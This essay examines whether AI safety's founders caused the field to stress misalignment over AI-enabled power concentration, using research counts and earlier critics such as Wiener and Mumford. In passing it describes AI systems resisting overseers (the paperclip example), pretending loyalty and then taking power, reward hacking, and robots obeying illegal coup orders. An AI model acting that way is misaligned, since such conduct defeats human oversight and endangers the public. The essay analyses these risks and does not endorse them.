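# Whether AI safety put misalignment before power concentration because of who founded it

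## The claim, its terms and its rivals

AI safety is the field of research that tries to prevent artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, above all harm on the scale of human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. It took shape between about 2000 and 2014 in a few small institutes and blogs. Most of its early work concerned the danger that engineers would build a machine far more intelligent than people and give it the wrong goals. Early researchers wrote much less about people using AI to seize power, or about societies losing control of their own affairs without any rogue machine. Some critics attribute this to the founders' politics, training and place in the technology world. Others answer that anyone who accepted the founders' theory and forecasts would have set much the same priorities.

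### The dangers and where they overlap

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its makers or users did not intend. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) retells the best-known illustration, which comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Someone asks a superintelligent machine to make as many paperclips as possible. The machine turns the Earth, including its inhabitants, into a paperclip factory and resists its overseers because their interference would mean fewer paperclips.

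Power concentration here means a small group of people using AI to gain unchecked power over everyone else. Even a dictator today depends on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse an order. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a research report on how a few people could use AI to take over a state, describes a military that buys robots to replace its soldiers during a period of international tension. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict. In some circumstances the robots will therefore obey the head of state even when the order is illegal and could bring about a coup. Power can also be concentrated without a coup. In an invented scenario from *Extreme power concentration*, a guide by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, two AI companies' systems draft a government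 council's proposals, evaluate its options and filter what its members read. By 2035 every major decision goes the way the companies' executives want.

Structural risk is harm that arises from how AI changes incentives and institutions, with no single faulty system or malicious user to blame. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) set out the idea in *Thinking About Risks From AI* because analysts tended to sort every AI risk into accidents and misuse. Their historical example is the European railway network before the First World War. The trains ran as designed, but their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent reading, which historians still debate, this helped turn a largely defensive crisis into a general war. In a nuclear example, AI makes it easier to find an enemy's hidden missiles and submarines, so each side feels pressure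 to escalate first, even if no AI system takes part in the fighting. Zwetsloot and Dafoe treat the cause as structural if the level of risk would stay about the same had one agent behaved differently.

Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in each. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) observes that these institutions serve people partly because they need people. A state funded by taxes on its citizens' labour has a reason to give them a say, and that reason becomes much weaker if the state lives on taxes from AI profits instead, even if it goes on holding elections. One part of society cannot easily rescue another, because the companies that gain from replacing workers can spend their gains on shaping policy and public opinion. Most of this is structural risk in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's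 sense, because a firm that refuses to automate loses its place to one that automates.

The most awkward overlap concerns the word "aligned". Burden defines an aligned system as one that behaves according to the values of some particular entity, which may be a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. Under this definition, an AI army that faithfully serves a would-be dictator is aligned. Forethought accordingly treats coups as a risk whether or not alignment research succeeds. If it succeeds, a leader can align AI systems with himself instead of the public good. If it fails without anyone noticing, plotters may seize power using systems that only pretend to be loyal, then lose that power to those systems.

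Some early writers wanted AI to be aligned with humanity as a whole rather than with its owner. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who with Bostrom did most to shape the early field, proposed that a powerful AI should carry out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster, wherever those wishes agree. He called this coherent extrapolated volition. The dictator's loyal army fails that standard, even though it is completely aligned with the dictator. The word "alignment" alone therefore does not show whether a text bears on the concentration of power.

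Some cases of power concentration fit none of the usual categories of AI risk. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a plan for Google DeepMind by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), defines misuse as a user instructing an AI system to cause harm against the developer's intent. It defines misalignment as the system knowingly causing harm against the developer's intent. If the developer is planning a coup, the system does what the developer intends, so neither definition applies. The paper's definition of structural risk does not apply either, because it covers only harms that a change in one person's behaviour would not have prevented. Shah and colleagues warn that their categories are not exhaustive, but the cases they miss include coups by the leaders of AI projects, whom Forethought ranks among the most likely plotters.

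Misalignment can also develop slowly. In one scenario by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, which Burden describes, companies and governments hand more and more work to AI systems trained to pursue poor substitutes for what people want, such as fewer reported crimes instead of fewer crimes. Humans eventually lose most of their control without any single moment of takeover. Kulveit and colleagues argue that something similar could happen without any coordinated bid for power by AI systems, and that aligning each system with its designers' intentions would not prevent it. They also describe economies and states as more or less "aligned" with human preferences. By that usage, almost any social ill would count as misalignment, so for comparing the dangers it is better to use the word only for AI systems.

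### Who counts as a founder

The founders are the writers, organisers and funders who set the first AI safety agenda. Burden's history of the period centres on two of them, Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, at first to build a safe superintelligence. The institute later turned to the dangers of superintelligence and changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 and gathered the main arguments in the book *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought them to a much wider audience.

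Several other people contributed alongside these two. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued that AI systems with almost any goal would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and resist changes to that goal. Robin Hanson, an economist, shared a blog with Yudkowsky and disputed his forecast of a sudden leap in machine intelligence. Carl Shulman, a researcher who worked with both institutes, wrote on arms races and arms control in AI. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, was an early donor to the Singularity Institute. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, also donated to it and helped start a centre for the study of existential risk at Cambridge.

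This leaves out some people who supplied ideas earlier. In the 1960s, the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines, and the novelist Vernor Vinge developed the idea in 1993. Neither built an organisation around it. This also leaves out nearly everyone who joined after 2014.

Any such list risks being circular. If only people who worried about misalignment count as founders of AI safety, then the founders worried about misalignment by definition. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) raise a related difficulty about the field's borders in *What Is AI Safety?*, arguing that AI safety should include every research project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. Work on the private concentration of power would then belong to the field, although people in it often treat such work as marginal or as a separate subject. The field's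 record on power looks better on this definition, because existing scholarship would count as part of it. But the dispute about the founders concerns the narrower community that grew up around Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's institutes, and part of the task is to explain why that community defined the field as it did.

### The claim and the other explanations

Stated in full, the claim that the field neglected power because of who founded it comes to this:

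1. AI safety gave misalignment much more attention than power concentration, structural risk and gradual disempowerment.
2. The founders differed, in ways that matter here, from other people who might have started the field.
3. That difference caused the uneven attention.

Few people in the field would dispute that attention was uneven. Kulveit and colleagues report that two kinds of scenario motivated most work on existential risk from AI: abrupt action by misaligned systems, and misuse, meaning things like cyberattacks and engineered pathogens rather than coups. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, describes those scenarios as recent and attributes the conventional story of sudden takeover to Yudkowsky and Bostrom, among others. When interviewers for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked people in the field how AI might cause an existential disaster,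 the most common answer was takeover by an unaligned AI, though some respondents stressed extreme inequality, gradual disempowerment or the collapse of institutions. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* puts the number of people working on alignment and control at around 1,000 and the number working on many other risks in the tens.

Critics who say that the founders differed from others do not always say whom they are comparing them with. Mainstream computer scientists, arms control experts, historians and trade unionists could each have started a field concerned with dangerous AI, and each group would have differed from the founders in different ways. Critics also focus on different features of the founders. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* points to the belief that a small group of very smart people could save the world without asking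 anyone. Other critics point to libertarian politics, or to a training in philosophy and programming with little study of institutions.

The causal step is by far the hardest to establish. Biologists speak of a founder effect when a few settlers carry only part of their parent population's genes to a new place, and their descendants remain genetically distinctive long afterwards. For something similar to have happened in AI safety, other people starting in the same years with the same information would have to have divided their attention differently. This could be false even if the first two statements on the list are true. The claim also doesn't settle whether the priorities were right, because people may rank dangers correctly for reasons that have more to do with their temperament than with the evidence.

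Four other explanations compete with this one.

- **Theory.** The founders modelled advanced AI as a single rational agent, an idealised decision maker that picks the action with the highest expected value by its own goals, and in such a model the danger lies in the goals.
- **Forecasts.** They expected a fast takeoff, a jump from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI within days, weeks or months, which would give one system the power to dominate the world before politics could react.
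- **Neglectedness.** They looked for problems on which few people and little money were already at work, and governments, courts and scholars had worried about concentrated power for centuries.
- **Severity.** They judged that a misaligned superintelligence could kill everyone, whereas a tyrant with obedient machines would probably leave survivors.

These rivals compete with the founder explanation only up to a point. The founders may have adopted the theory of the rational agent because they were the sort of people who enjoy decision theory, in which case the theory is part of the founder explanation. The question is whether other people in their place would have adopted the same premise. Burden gives a reason to think that some would have, since the founders' use of rational agents mirrored a trend in AI research at large. Mainstream computer scientists might well have started the field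 with the same model, though political scientists would have been much less likely to.

### Four tests

An explanation based on the founders' outlook has to show why that outlook would lead them to neglect the concentration of power rather than worry about it. A founder who distrusts governments might ignore politics as a subject, but might equally develop a special dread of a state with an army of obedient machines. Since the same outlook could lead to either result, it doesn't explain which one occurred unless someone describes the mechanism and finds it at work in the early texts.

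One test is whether founders with different views chose different dangers. Hanson is a useful case because he moved in the same circles as Yudkowsky but rejected his forecast. If people who shared a forecast feared the same things whatever their politics, the forecast probably explains their fears. The critics have a better case if fears followed politics instead, whatever the forecast. Seven people are enough for case studies but far too few for a statistical sample.

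*Did people from other backgrounds rank the dangers differently?* Zwetsloot and Dafoe offer some evidence that they did. Both had worked on international politics, and they urged the field to bring in social scientists and historians, who study how bad outcomes come about without anyone wanting them. But newcomers also look for gaps in a field, so a political scientist who finds misalignment already well covered has good reason to write about something else, even if she thinks misalignment is the greater danger. People who came to the dangers of AI independently of the founders, or who ranked several dangers side by side, are better evidence.

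It is hard to tell whether priorities shifted because the people changed or because the premises changed, since both changed at about the same time. According to Burden, after 2014 researchers began to question the assumption of sudden progress, while the growth of AI governance brought in social and political scientists. Some came to look for policy answers to misalignment. Others came because researchers were already accepting that technical error was not the only source of existential risk, so the change in people was partly a result of the change in premises.

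Cases in which one of the two changed and the priority did not are therefore more informative. The Google DeepMind plan is one. Shah and colleagues assume that AI capabilities will not make large discontinuous jumps, though they allow that progress may become very fast. They still leave structural risk outside the plan's scope, arguing that it often calls for new norms and institutions, which an AI developer can do little to supply. Allan Dafoe, one of the plan's thirty authors, had made the case for a structural perspective with Zwetsloot six years earlier. One author is weak evidence, but his example suggests that what researchers work on may depend on who employs them as well as on where they come from.

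## How much attention each danger received

Nobody can measure attention directly, so the best evidence is counts of events, grants, papers and staff. None of the people who made these counts set out to compare misalignment with power concentration, and most of their figures cover only the past decade or so. In those years, by every count, AI safety put much more effort into misaligned systems than into people using AI to seize power. The size of the gap depends on how much general AI policy work one includes as work on power concentration.

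### Events and grants

A chronology of AI safety compiled in 2026 reaches further back than the other series. It lists 323 documented events between 2005 and June 2026, such as the founding of an institute, a grant or an important paper, involving 129 actors. Its compiler sorted the events into 18 directions of work, including interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model, and evaluations, which test models for dangerous abilities. None of the 18 covers power concentration. A paper on AI-enabled coups would fall under governance or "macrostrategy", meaning broad reasoning about global risks. The missing category partly reflects the compiler's choices, but it also suggests that by 2026 such work was still too small or too scattered to look like a separate branch.

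The clearest trend in the chronology is a move from philosophy to engineering. Foundations and strategy, a group of research directions that includes macrostrategy and the mathematical theory of ideal agents, accounted for 67% of events in 2005–2013 but only 6% in 2024–2026, by which time technical safety had risen to about 60%. This trend does not show that attention moved from one danger to another, because a strategy paper from 2010 could have been about dictators, and some technical work today guards against them. For example, 80,000 Hours includes audits for secret loyalties (a model's hidden allegiance to one person or a small group) among the ways to prevent power grabs.

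The early figure of 67% also represents only six of nine events. The compiler warns that the number of events in a period reflects how thoroughly the dataset covers it and is a poor guide to how much happened. Recent years look busy partly because the compiler searched them in far more detail.

Governance accounts for 26 of the 82 non-grant events since 2024, more than any other direction. These are largely summits, laws and company commitments. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, for instance, 16 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks with risk thresholds. Such a promise may restrain what a company builds, but it offers little protection against the company's leaders, who remain in charge.

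Grants give a rough idea of the difference in scale. As of September 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of one public grant round on AI-enabled power concentration, worth $4 million, though more money was available privately. That year Open Philanthropy, long the field's main philanthropic funder, announced $40 million for proposals on technical AI safety.

### Papers on safety and papers on ethics

Scholars of AI ethics, which covers fairness, accountability and the harms of existing systems, have also written about power. If they rarely work with safety researchers, the safety literature could neglect power even though ethics scholars write about it. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how separate the two fields are. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 keywords typical of safety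 and 102 typical of ethics. They then used a language model to discard papers mainly about something else, which left 6,442. They counted a paper as pure safety or pure ethics if all its keywords came from one list. These two groups made up 45% and 46% of the papers, and fewer than 10% used keywords from both lists.

Roytburg and Miller then built a network by linking authors who had written a paper together. Of these links, 83.1% joined people in the same field. If the field labels were random and the two groups were similar in size, about half would. Chains of up to five links connected 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random.

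Roytburg and Miller conclude that contact between AI safety and AI ethics depends on a few individuals, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest chains between the fields. This evidence is weaker than it looks. When they shuffled the field labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of the concentration doesn't depend on which field each author belongs to. Although the fields are separate, about half of the authors with two or more papers had used keywords from both the safety and ethics lists.

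For the question of power, the choice of keywords matters more than the network. The ethics list includes "power asymmetry", "digital colonialism", "economic displacement" and "AI governance". The safety list has "power-seeking", "AI arms race" and "multipolar dynamics", which means competition among many AI systems or their owners. A paper about who controls AI would therefore tend to count as ethics, or at least as mixed, even if a safety researcher wrote it. The network is good evidence that the two groups seldom collaborate, but much poorer evidence that ethics scholars studied power and safety researchers did not, because that division is partly built into the keyword lists.

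Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, largely avoid this problem, because they sorted papers by where they came from. Their safety collection has 1,780 papers, drawn from an earlier survey and from the output of prominent safety laboratories and researchers. Their ethics collection has 1,770 papers from the two main ethics conferences since 2018. One of the authors read every title and abstract and assigned each paper up to three kinds of risk. These are the counts that bear most closely on misalignment and power, along with the largest ethics category for comparison:

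| Collection | Kind of risk | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Wrongly specified goals and rewards | 145 | 8.1% |
| Safety | Instrumental goals, such as gaining resources as a means to something else | 120 | 6.7% |
| Safety | Systemic risks that accumulate | 114 | 6.4% |
| Safety | Reward hacking, or scoring well without doing the intended task | 97 | 5.4% |
| Safety | Political destabilisation and AI-assisted coups | 20 | 1.1% |
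| Ethics | Bias in automated decisions | 843 | 47.6% |
| Ethics | Corporate capture of governance and regulation | 75 | 4.2% |
| Ethics | Algorithmic management and surveillance of workers | 22 | 1.2% |
| Ethics | Unequal wages, job losses and mass unemployment | 15 | 0.8% |

In the safety collection, about seven times as many papers cover wrongly specified goals and rewards as cover coups and destabilisation. Adding five related categories, including resistance to shutdown and pretending to be aligned, brings the total to 443, or 22 times as many. That total counts papers with several of these labels more than once, so the true ratio for all six categories is between 7 and 22.

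Even that range is a rough guide. A slow build-up of corporate power might fall under systemic risks, which have nearly as many papers as instrumental goals. Some of the papers on goals and rewards also deal with everyday training problems that don't involve superintelligence. The largest category in the safety collection is suboptimal modelling choices, with 282 papers. Misalignment received far more attention than coups, but it was not the subject of most recent papers, many of which are about making ordinary systems reliable.

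Ethics scholars came somewhat closer to the subject of power, mainly through work on companies that shape their own regulation. But this was also a small part of their output, and nearly half their papers concerned biased decisions. The ethics categories do not include coups, so the counts cannot show whether anyone at those conferences wrote about them. It is therefore only partly true that power was studied in another literature, because ethics scholars studied only some forms of it, mostly those that companies and employers already hold. The safety collection contained little work on how a few people might use far more capable AI to take over a state, and the ethics collection probably contained little as well.

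### People

80,000 Hours, which wants more people to take up the problem, knows of a few dozen people working to reduce the risk of AI-enabled power concentration, and fewer who do so full time. A 2025 count of AI safety organisations found about 1,100 full-time equivalents, 600 in technical work and 500 in non-technical work. If "a few dozen" means 24 to 48 people, they make up between 2% and 4% of the field, and there are roughly 12 to 25 technical staff for each of them. Not all the technical staff work on misalignment, since some study jailbreaks or other kinds of misuse.

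The share rises to about 20% of the field if it includes the 223 staff at organisations in the "governance" category. Counting everyone in non-technical work raises it to 45%, but that group includes forecasters and campaigners for a pause in AI development. Both figures are far too high as estimates of work on power concentration. The largest governance body on the list is the European Union's AI Office, with 50 people. Its officials may limit what AI companies can do, but they may be concerned with faulty products rather than a company taking over a government.

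Some organisations are harder to classify. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of large technology companies, is listed with 15 staff. Counting them among the few dozen would raise the share by more than a percentage point. Formation Research is the only organisation in the count with a category of its own that comes close to power concentration. Two people there work on "lock-in", the risk that a bad state of affairs becomes permanent.

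The count is too high in some places and too low in others. The first version listed one organisation twice, with 10 staff in one place and 40 in another. A researcher at a university centre with 10 listed staff put the real number at about 18, while someone at another institute guessed that only a quarter of its 25 listed staff worked on the risks in question. The count also omits many academics who work on safety but belong to no safety organisation. These errors could change the total by hundreds, but the few dozen people working on power concentration would still be a small share of the field, and a larger total would make that share even smaller.

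Non-technical work has grown quickly. The same author's estimate for 2022 was 300 technical and 100 non-technical staff, so the non-technical share rose from 25% to about 45% in three years, though part of the rise may come from a more complete list of organisations. This growth may have little to do with concerns about power. When the interviewers for *Big Picture AI Safety* asked how the field might prevent disaster, people talked mostly about technical solutions, a safety mindset among AI researchers, sensible regulation and a more fundamental science of AI. The research directions that excited them most included governance, interpretability and tests of a model's outward behaviour. Better rules for AI companies could help against either danger, so an interest in governance does not show which one a person has in mind.

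### The years before 2013

These numbers are least informative about the period that matters most for judging the founders' influence. The chronology contains only five events from 2005 to 2012, all of them foundings or relaunches of organisations, which don't show what the staff went on to write about. Roytburg and Miller leave out everything before 2020, as well as papers that appeared only as preprints. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh include some older safety papers but no blog posts, and Yudkowsky, Hanson and others held many of their early arguments on blogs.

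Headcounts are also unreliable. The 2025 count uses each organisation's present number of staff for every year since it was founded, which exaggerates the early years. It gave about 50 technical researchers for 2015. Someone who was around at the time guessed that at most 30 people were doing research on existential risk from AI, and the count's author agreed that 50 was too high. In a field of 30 people, the 2% to 4% who now work on power concentration would be about one person. Whether that person existed could depend on a single hiring decision or one researcher's taste, so a headcount of zero would be weak evidence that the founders dismissed the subject.

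A count of topics also doesn't show how writers ranked them. One writer might give tyranny a single paragraph because it seemed unimportant, or because it seemed obvious and other people were already dealing with it. Another might have thought dictators were the greater danger but seen no useful research to do about them. If both worked mainly on misalignment, both would add to its total. For the years before 2013, the better evidence is what the founders wrote about power and the reasons they gave for working on something else.

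## Earlier warnings that computers would serve the powerful

When Yudkowsky founded his institute in 2000, writers had been arguing for half a century that computers would strengthen whoever already held power. Several of them were mathematicians or programmers, and at least one also worried about machines with the wrong goals. The founders could therefore have drawn on this earlier work.

### Wiener's two worries

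Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, and published a book on it in 1948. That December a Dominican friar, Dominique Dubarle, reviewed the book in *Le Monde*. *La machine à gouverner* (Triclot, 2010) treats his article as a dystopia from the birth of computing. Dubarle imagined a machine for governing, which would gather data on production, markets and public opinion and work out the most favourable decision. The state that owned it would be the best-informed player in every contest. That state would not need violence, because it could offer any rival a choice between immediate ruin and planned co-operation. Dubarle thought such a system could be stable if most people were ignorant enough for a skilled player to exploit, or if they willingly left their decisions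 to a privileged few.

Wiener (1950), in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, quoted the review at length but feared a different danger, that one person or a bloc of people would use such machines to increase their control over everyone else. He did not expect the machine itself to take control, because it was far too crude to act on purposes of its own. He also feared that rulers could manage people just as mechanically without the machine. He thought policymakers on both sides of the Cold War were already doing this by applying game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, to war and propaganda.

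Wiener saw a similar danger in the economy, where factory owners stood to gain. He argued that anyone whose work competes with slave labour must accept the conditions of slave labour, and that automatic machines were the equivalent of slaves. In a 1949 essay that went unpublished at the time, he warned of an "industrial revolution of unmitigated cruelty" if factories went on valuing people as they did then. The journalist John Markoff later described the essay in the *New York Times*.

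His remedies were mostly intellectual. He backed Dubarle's suggestion that cybernetics teams include anthropologists and a philosopher, and he wanted engineers to ask what their purposes should be as well as how to achieve them. He also decided to publicise the technology's dangers instead of keeping his work secret, according to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017). These measures might make scientists more careful, but they would do little to stop a ruler who already owned the machine.

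The same chapter of the book raises the other worry. Wiener compared a machine that can learn to the djinnee in the bottle, because nothing obliges it to make decisions its owners would accept. This was his main subject ten years later. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) described a checkers program that could beat its own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of practice and instruction. The program improved by using past games to adjust the weight it gave to each feature of the board. Wiener argued that because such machines act faster than people can follow, their owners may not understand what is going wrong until it is too late to intervene. The owners therefore need to be sure that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really want. For example, a machine trained on war games with badly chosen rules might win on points at the cost of national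 survival.

Between the book and the essay, Wiener changed his mind about Samuel Butler, the Victorian novelist who had imagined machines conquering mankind. In the book, revised in 1954, he advised readers not to take Butler's foresight too seriously. In the 1960 essay, he complained that people dismissed it too easily and wrote that Butler's catastrophe was coming nearer as machines improved. He was still a professor at MIT, but he could now point to working machines that learned. His case suggests that people may stress a different danger when their view of what machines can do changes, even if their background stays the same. But it is only one case, and in the essay Wiener did not withdraw his earlier warning.

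### The national data centre

In the 1960s, Americans argued publicly about a much simpler system, a national data centre for research. A committee of social scientists led by the economist Richard Ruggles recommended in April 1965 that the federal government set one up. *Statistical Déjà Vu* (Kraus, 2013) recounts that twenty agencies held more than 600 major data sets, on about 100 million punchcards and 30,000 computer tapes, and that researchers often couldn't find out what existed. Edgar Dunn, a consultant who reviewed the plan for the government, concluded that being able to link the records mattered more than storing the files together.

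Congress was alarmed that officials could link tax, health, school and police files to assemble a dossier on anyone. At hearings in 1966, the plan's supporters could not explain how their centre would differ from a system for compiling dossiers. Cornelius Gallagher, who chaired the House subcommittee on invasion of privacy, accepted that nobody intended to compile them, but he worried about what "an innocent statistical center" might become as officials added more information over the years. The threats he listed included some that could arise without a tyrant, such as errors in the data, technical malfunctions and misuse by staff or remote users. Vance Packard, a writer on social trends, told the subcommittee that an American Big Brother might turn out to be a bureaucrat obsessed with efficiency.

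Gallagher expected power to move from elected officials and generals to a small bureaucratic elite. Holt suggests in *60 Years Ago, Congress Warned Us About the Surveillance State. What Happened?* that Gallagher saw the danger so clearly because the FBI had been violating his privacy for years. If so, his history shaped which danger he noticed, which is a small example of what critics say about the founders of AI safety.

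The legal scholar Alan Westin gave the opposition its best-known theory in *Privacy and Freedom* (1967). He defined privacy as people's claim to decide for themselves when, how and how far others learn about them, so his remedy was to give individuals control over their own records. IAPP's *Alan Westin's 'Privacy and Freedom' celebrates anniversary of release* (2022) reports that a 1967 *New York Times* review of the book carried his warning that private institutions as well as government officials might soon get intimate facts "at the touch of a computer button".

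In August 1968 the House subcommittee recommended postponing the centre until experts had fully explored ways to protect privacy. If the government built it, the subcommittee wanted an independent commission to run it and keep the data in aggregate form, so that nobody could identify individuals. The government never built it. The Privacy Act of 1974 gave Americans more information about the records that federal agencies kept, but as Holt points out, it did not stop the agencies from collecting them.

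Companies became the main holders of Americans' personal data instead. Holt argues that legislators focused so much on the state that they overlooked private power, and that the defeat of the data centre left a vacuum that corporations filled. The second claim is doubtful, because the centre would have held the government's own files and would not have stopped companies from gathering theirs. But the first is a difficulty for anyone trying to prevent the concentration of power. Congress took the danger seriously, acted early and blocked the project, and private companies still accumulated power over personal data.

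### Mumford's megamachine

Lewis Mumford, a historian and critic of technology, thought that computers were reviving a very old form of rule. His *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics* (1964) distinguished small-scale production, which the craftsman or farmer directs, from large systems run from the centre. He dated the large systems to around the fourth millennium BC, when kings began to organise thousands of people into labour gangs, armies and bureaucracies. In *The Myth of the Machine*, Vol. I (1967), and its 1970 sequel, *The Pentagon of Power*, he called this kind of organisation, whose parts were human beings, the megamachine.

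Mumford thought the system's most serious weakness was that its human parts could disobey. He argued that automation and computer control had overcome this weakness by replacing people who might have purposes of their own. Forethought made a very similar argument about robot soldiers sixty years later.

It is less clear who Mumford thought would gain. The ancient megamachine served a king, but he thought authority in the modern one lay in "the system itself", which trapped even its managers and scientists. On this point his view was closer to what Kulveit and colleagues call gradual disempowerment than to a warning about dictators. He thought people put up with the system because of what he called a "magnificent bribe". The system offers everyone food, transport, medical care and entertainment in quantities that even a privileged minority had hardly ever had before. In return, people must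 want only what it provides and accept everything it offers.

Mumford wanted to cut the system back until people could intervene in it again, even if that lowered output. He wanted authority to return to individuals and small self-governing groups, and proposed, for example, redesigning cities around walking. The essay does not explain how a country that did this could compete with rivals that did not. Zwetsloot and Dafoe would regard that competition as a large part of the problem.

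### Weizenbaum, Winner and the computer professionals

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, became famous in the 1960s for ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, and was disturbed by how readily people confided in it. In *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, Weizenbaum (1972) drew on Mumford's *The Pentagon of Power* and Wiener's 1960 essay to criticise the programs on which governments and armies relied. He pointed out that users can check a surprising answer from a mathematical program against a mathematical theory, whereas the military's programs were "enormous patchworks" of techniques that no theory explained. His examples included war games at the Pentagon and systems that selected targets in Vietnam.

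Weizenbaum developed the argument in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), contending that computers had arrived just in time to save institutions that might otherwise have had to change. A bureaucracy overwhelmed by paperwork could buy a computer instead of reforming or giving up some of its functions. In his account, the people who already ran large institutions benefited without having to seize anything.

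Weizenbaum's remedy was to keep computers away from certain tasks, however capable they became. Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a summary of the book, explains that this depends on a distinction between deciding and choosing. Deciding is a kind of calculation, which a programmer can in principle automate, while choosing takes judgement, including compassion and wisdom. The University of St Andrews' *What computers shouldn’t do* lists legal cases, psychotherapy and battlefield planning among the tasks he would have kept from machines. But an army or a company may gain by ignoring the rule, and Weizenbaum relied mainly on the conscience of computer scientists to uphold it.

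The political theorist Langdon Winner asked whether a technology's design could itself distribute power. In "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" (1980), he described new moulding machines at Cyrus McCormick's Chicago reaper factory in the 1880s. They made worse castings at a higher cost than the workers they replaced, but they let McCormick get rid of the skilled men who had organised the union. McCormick could have chosen differently, but Winner thought that some other technologies more or less require a particular form of rule. His main example was the atomic bomb, which a state can hold safely only under a strict and secretive chain of command.

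Winner's *The Whale and the Reactor*, which reprints the essay, describes apparently neutral tools as lasting frameworks for social and political action. He wanted citizens to examine major technologies as carefully as they examine laws, and to do so before engineers build them, because a design is harder to change once people have invested in it and grown used to it. Applied to AI, his distinction implies that better design and regulation could help if power concentrates because of how companies choose to build the systems. But if advanced AI resembles the bomb, making the systems obey their owners would not solve the problem.

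Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility turned such ideas into a campaign. Computer scientists in Palo Alto, California, founded the organisation in the early 1980s, mainly because they feared that computers would make nuclear war more likely. They opposed the US military's AI research programme and President Reagan's planned missile defence. They argued that nobody could test the defence's software under real conditions, that an attack would leave people too little time to correct it, and that authority over war would in effect pass to military planners and their programs. The group lobbied Congress, briefed journalists and urged colleagues to think about whom they worked for. It later also campaigned against government surveillance. It named its main award after Wiener and gave it to Weizenbaum in 1988.

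Wiener, Weizenbaum and the Palo Alto campaigners also had technical training, and they wrote about power. This is evidence against the explanation that AI safety's founders neglected power because they were trained in mathematics and programming. Experience of the state may matter more than academic training. Wiener had worked on anti-aircraft fire in the Second World War, Weizenbaum had left Nazi Germany as a boy, and the campaigners belonged to a profession that got much of its money from the Pentagon. The pattern is plausible, but it is based on a handful of people selected because they wrote about power.

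### Why so little of this reached AI safety

The founders may not have known this work, or they may have thought it irrelevant to machines more intelligent than people. There is little evidence of what they had read. A reference to Wiener in Yudkowsky's or Bostrom's early work would be only weak evidence that they knew his book on rulers, since it might be to his essay on runaway purposes. A missing reference would be consistent with either explanation.

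On LessWrong, the discussion site that Yudkowsky started, the post *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"* expresses surprise at how much the 1960 essay has in common with the site's own discussions of AI risk. The passages it quotes include the ones about the war game and the sorcerer's apprentice. If people on LessWrong had been choosing what to read by its relevance to superintelligence, they would have known this essay better than anything else by Wiener. The contributor's surprise therefore suggests that the community had overlooked older writing on computers in general, rather than considered the part about power and rejected it, though this is only one person's reaction.

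The argument that these earlier warnings were irrelevant to AI safety rests on what Wiener and Weizenbaum assumed. Wiener assumed that a governing machine would be helpless without its owners. Weizenbaum objected even to arguing about what computers could do in principle, because he thought the question already accepted too mechanical a picture of human beings. Anyone I. J. Good had persuaded that machines would soon design better machines would have found little in either account about what would happen next.

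Among more recent critics of concentrated power, Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues (2021) argue in *How AI Fails Us* that pursuing autonomous machines that outperform people puts capital and decisions in the hands of a few engineers. Their most extreme example is Microsoft's $1 billion investment through OpenAI, which had about 150 employees. They estimate that the money per person was similar to that at the Soviet Union's state planning agency in 1975. Yet many of them doubt that general machine intelligence is a well-defined goal. Someone who expected it to arrive could accept everything they say about OpenAI and still think that they, like the earlier critics, had missed the larger danger.

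Irrelevance is only a partial excuse, however, because some of the old arguments become stronger as machines improve. Mumford's is the clearest case, since a ruler needs soldiers and officials less as machines get better at their work. His argument depends on the machines continuing to obey, which Wiener doubted they would. He compared them with the educated Greek slaves of ancient Rome, who must often have dominated their less intelligent owners, and concluded that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". If he was right, a dictator with sufficiently intelligent machines would eventually lose power to them. Before then, there could still be a period in which machines were capable enough to replace an army and obedient enough to serve whoever owned them. Only people who expected that period to last days rather than years had some reason to ignore it.

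Critics in this tradition also framed their questions in a way that the founders could not easily take up. Weizenbaum complained that when large data banks threatened people, technologists asked how to make the data banks safe and forgot to ask whether anyone needed them. Yudkowsky had set out to build a superintelligence, so he was bound to ask how to make it safe. Some AI researchers had already read Weizenbaum's book as a moral attack on science, which cannot have helped it find readers among people who hoped for a great deal from technology.

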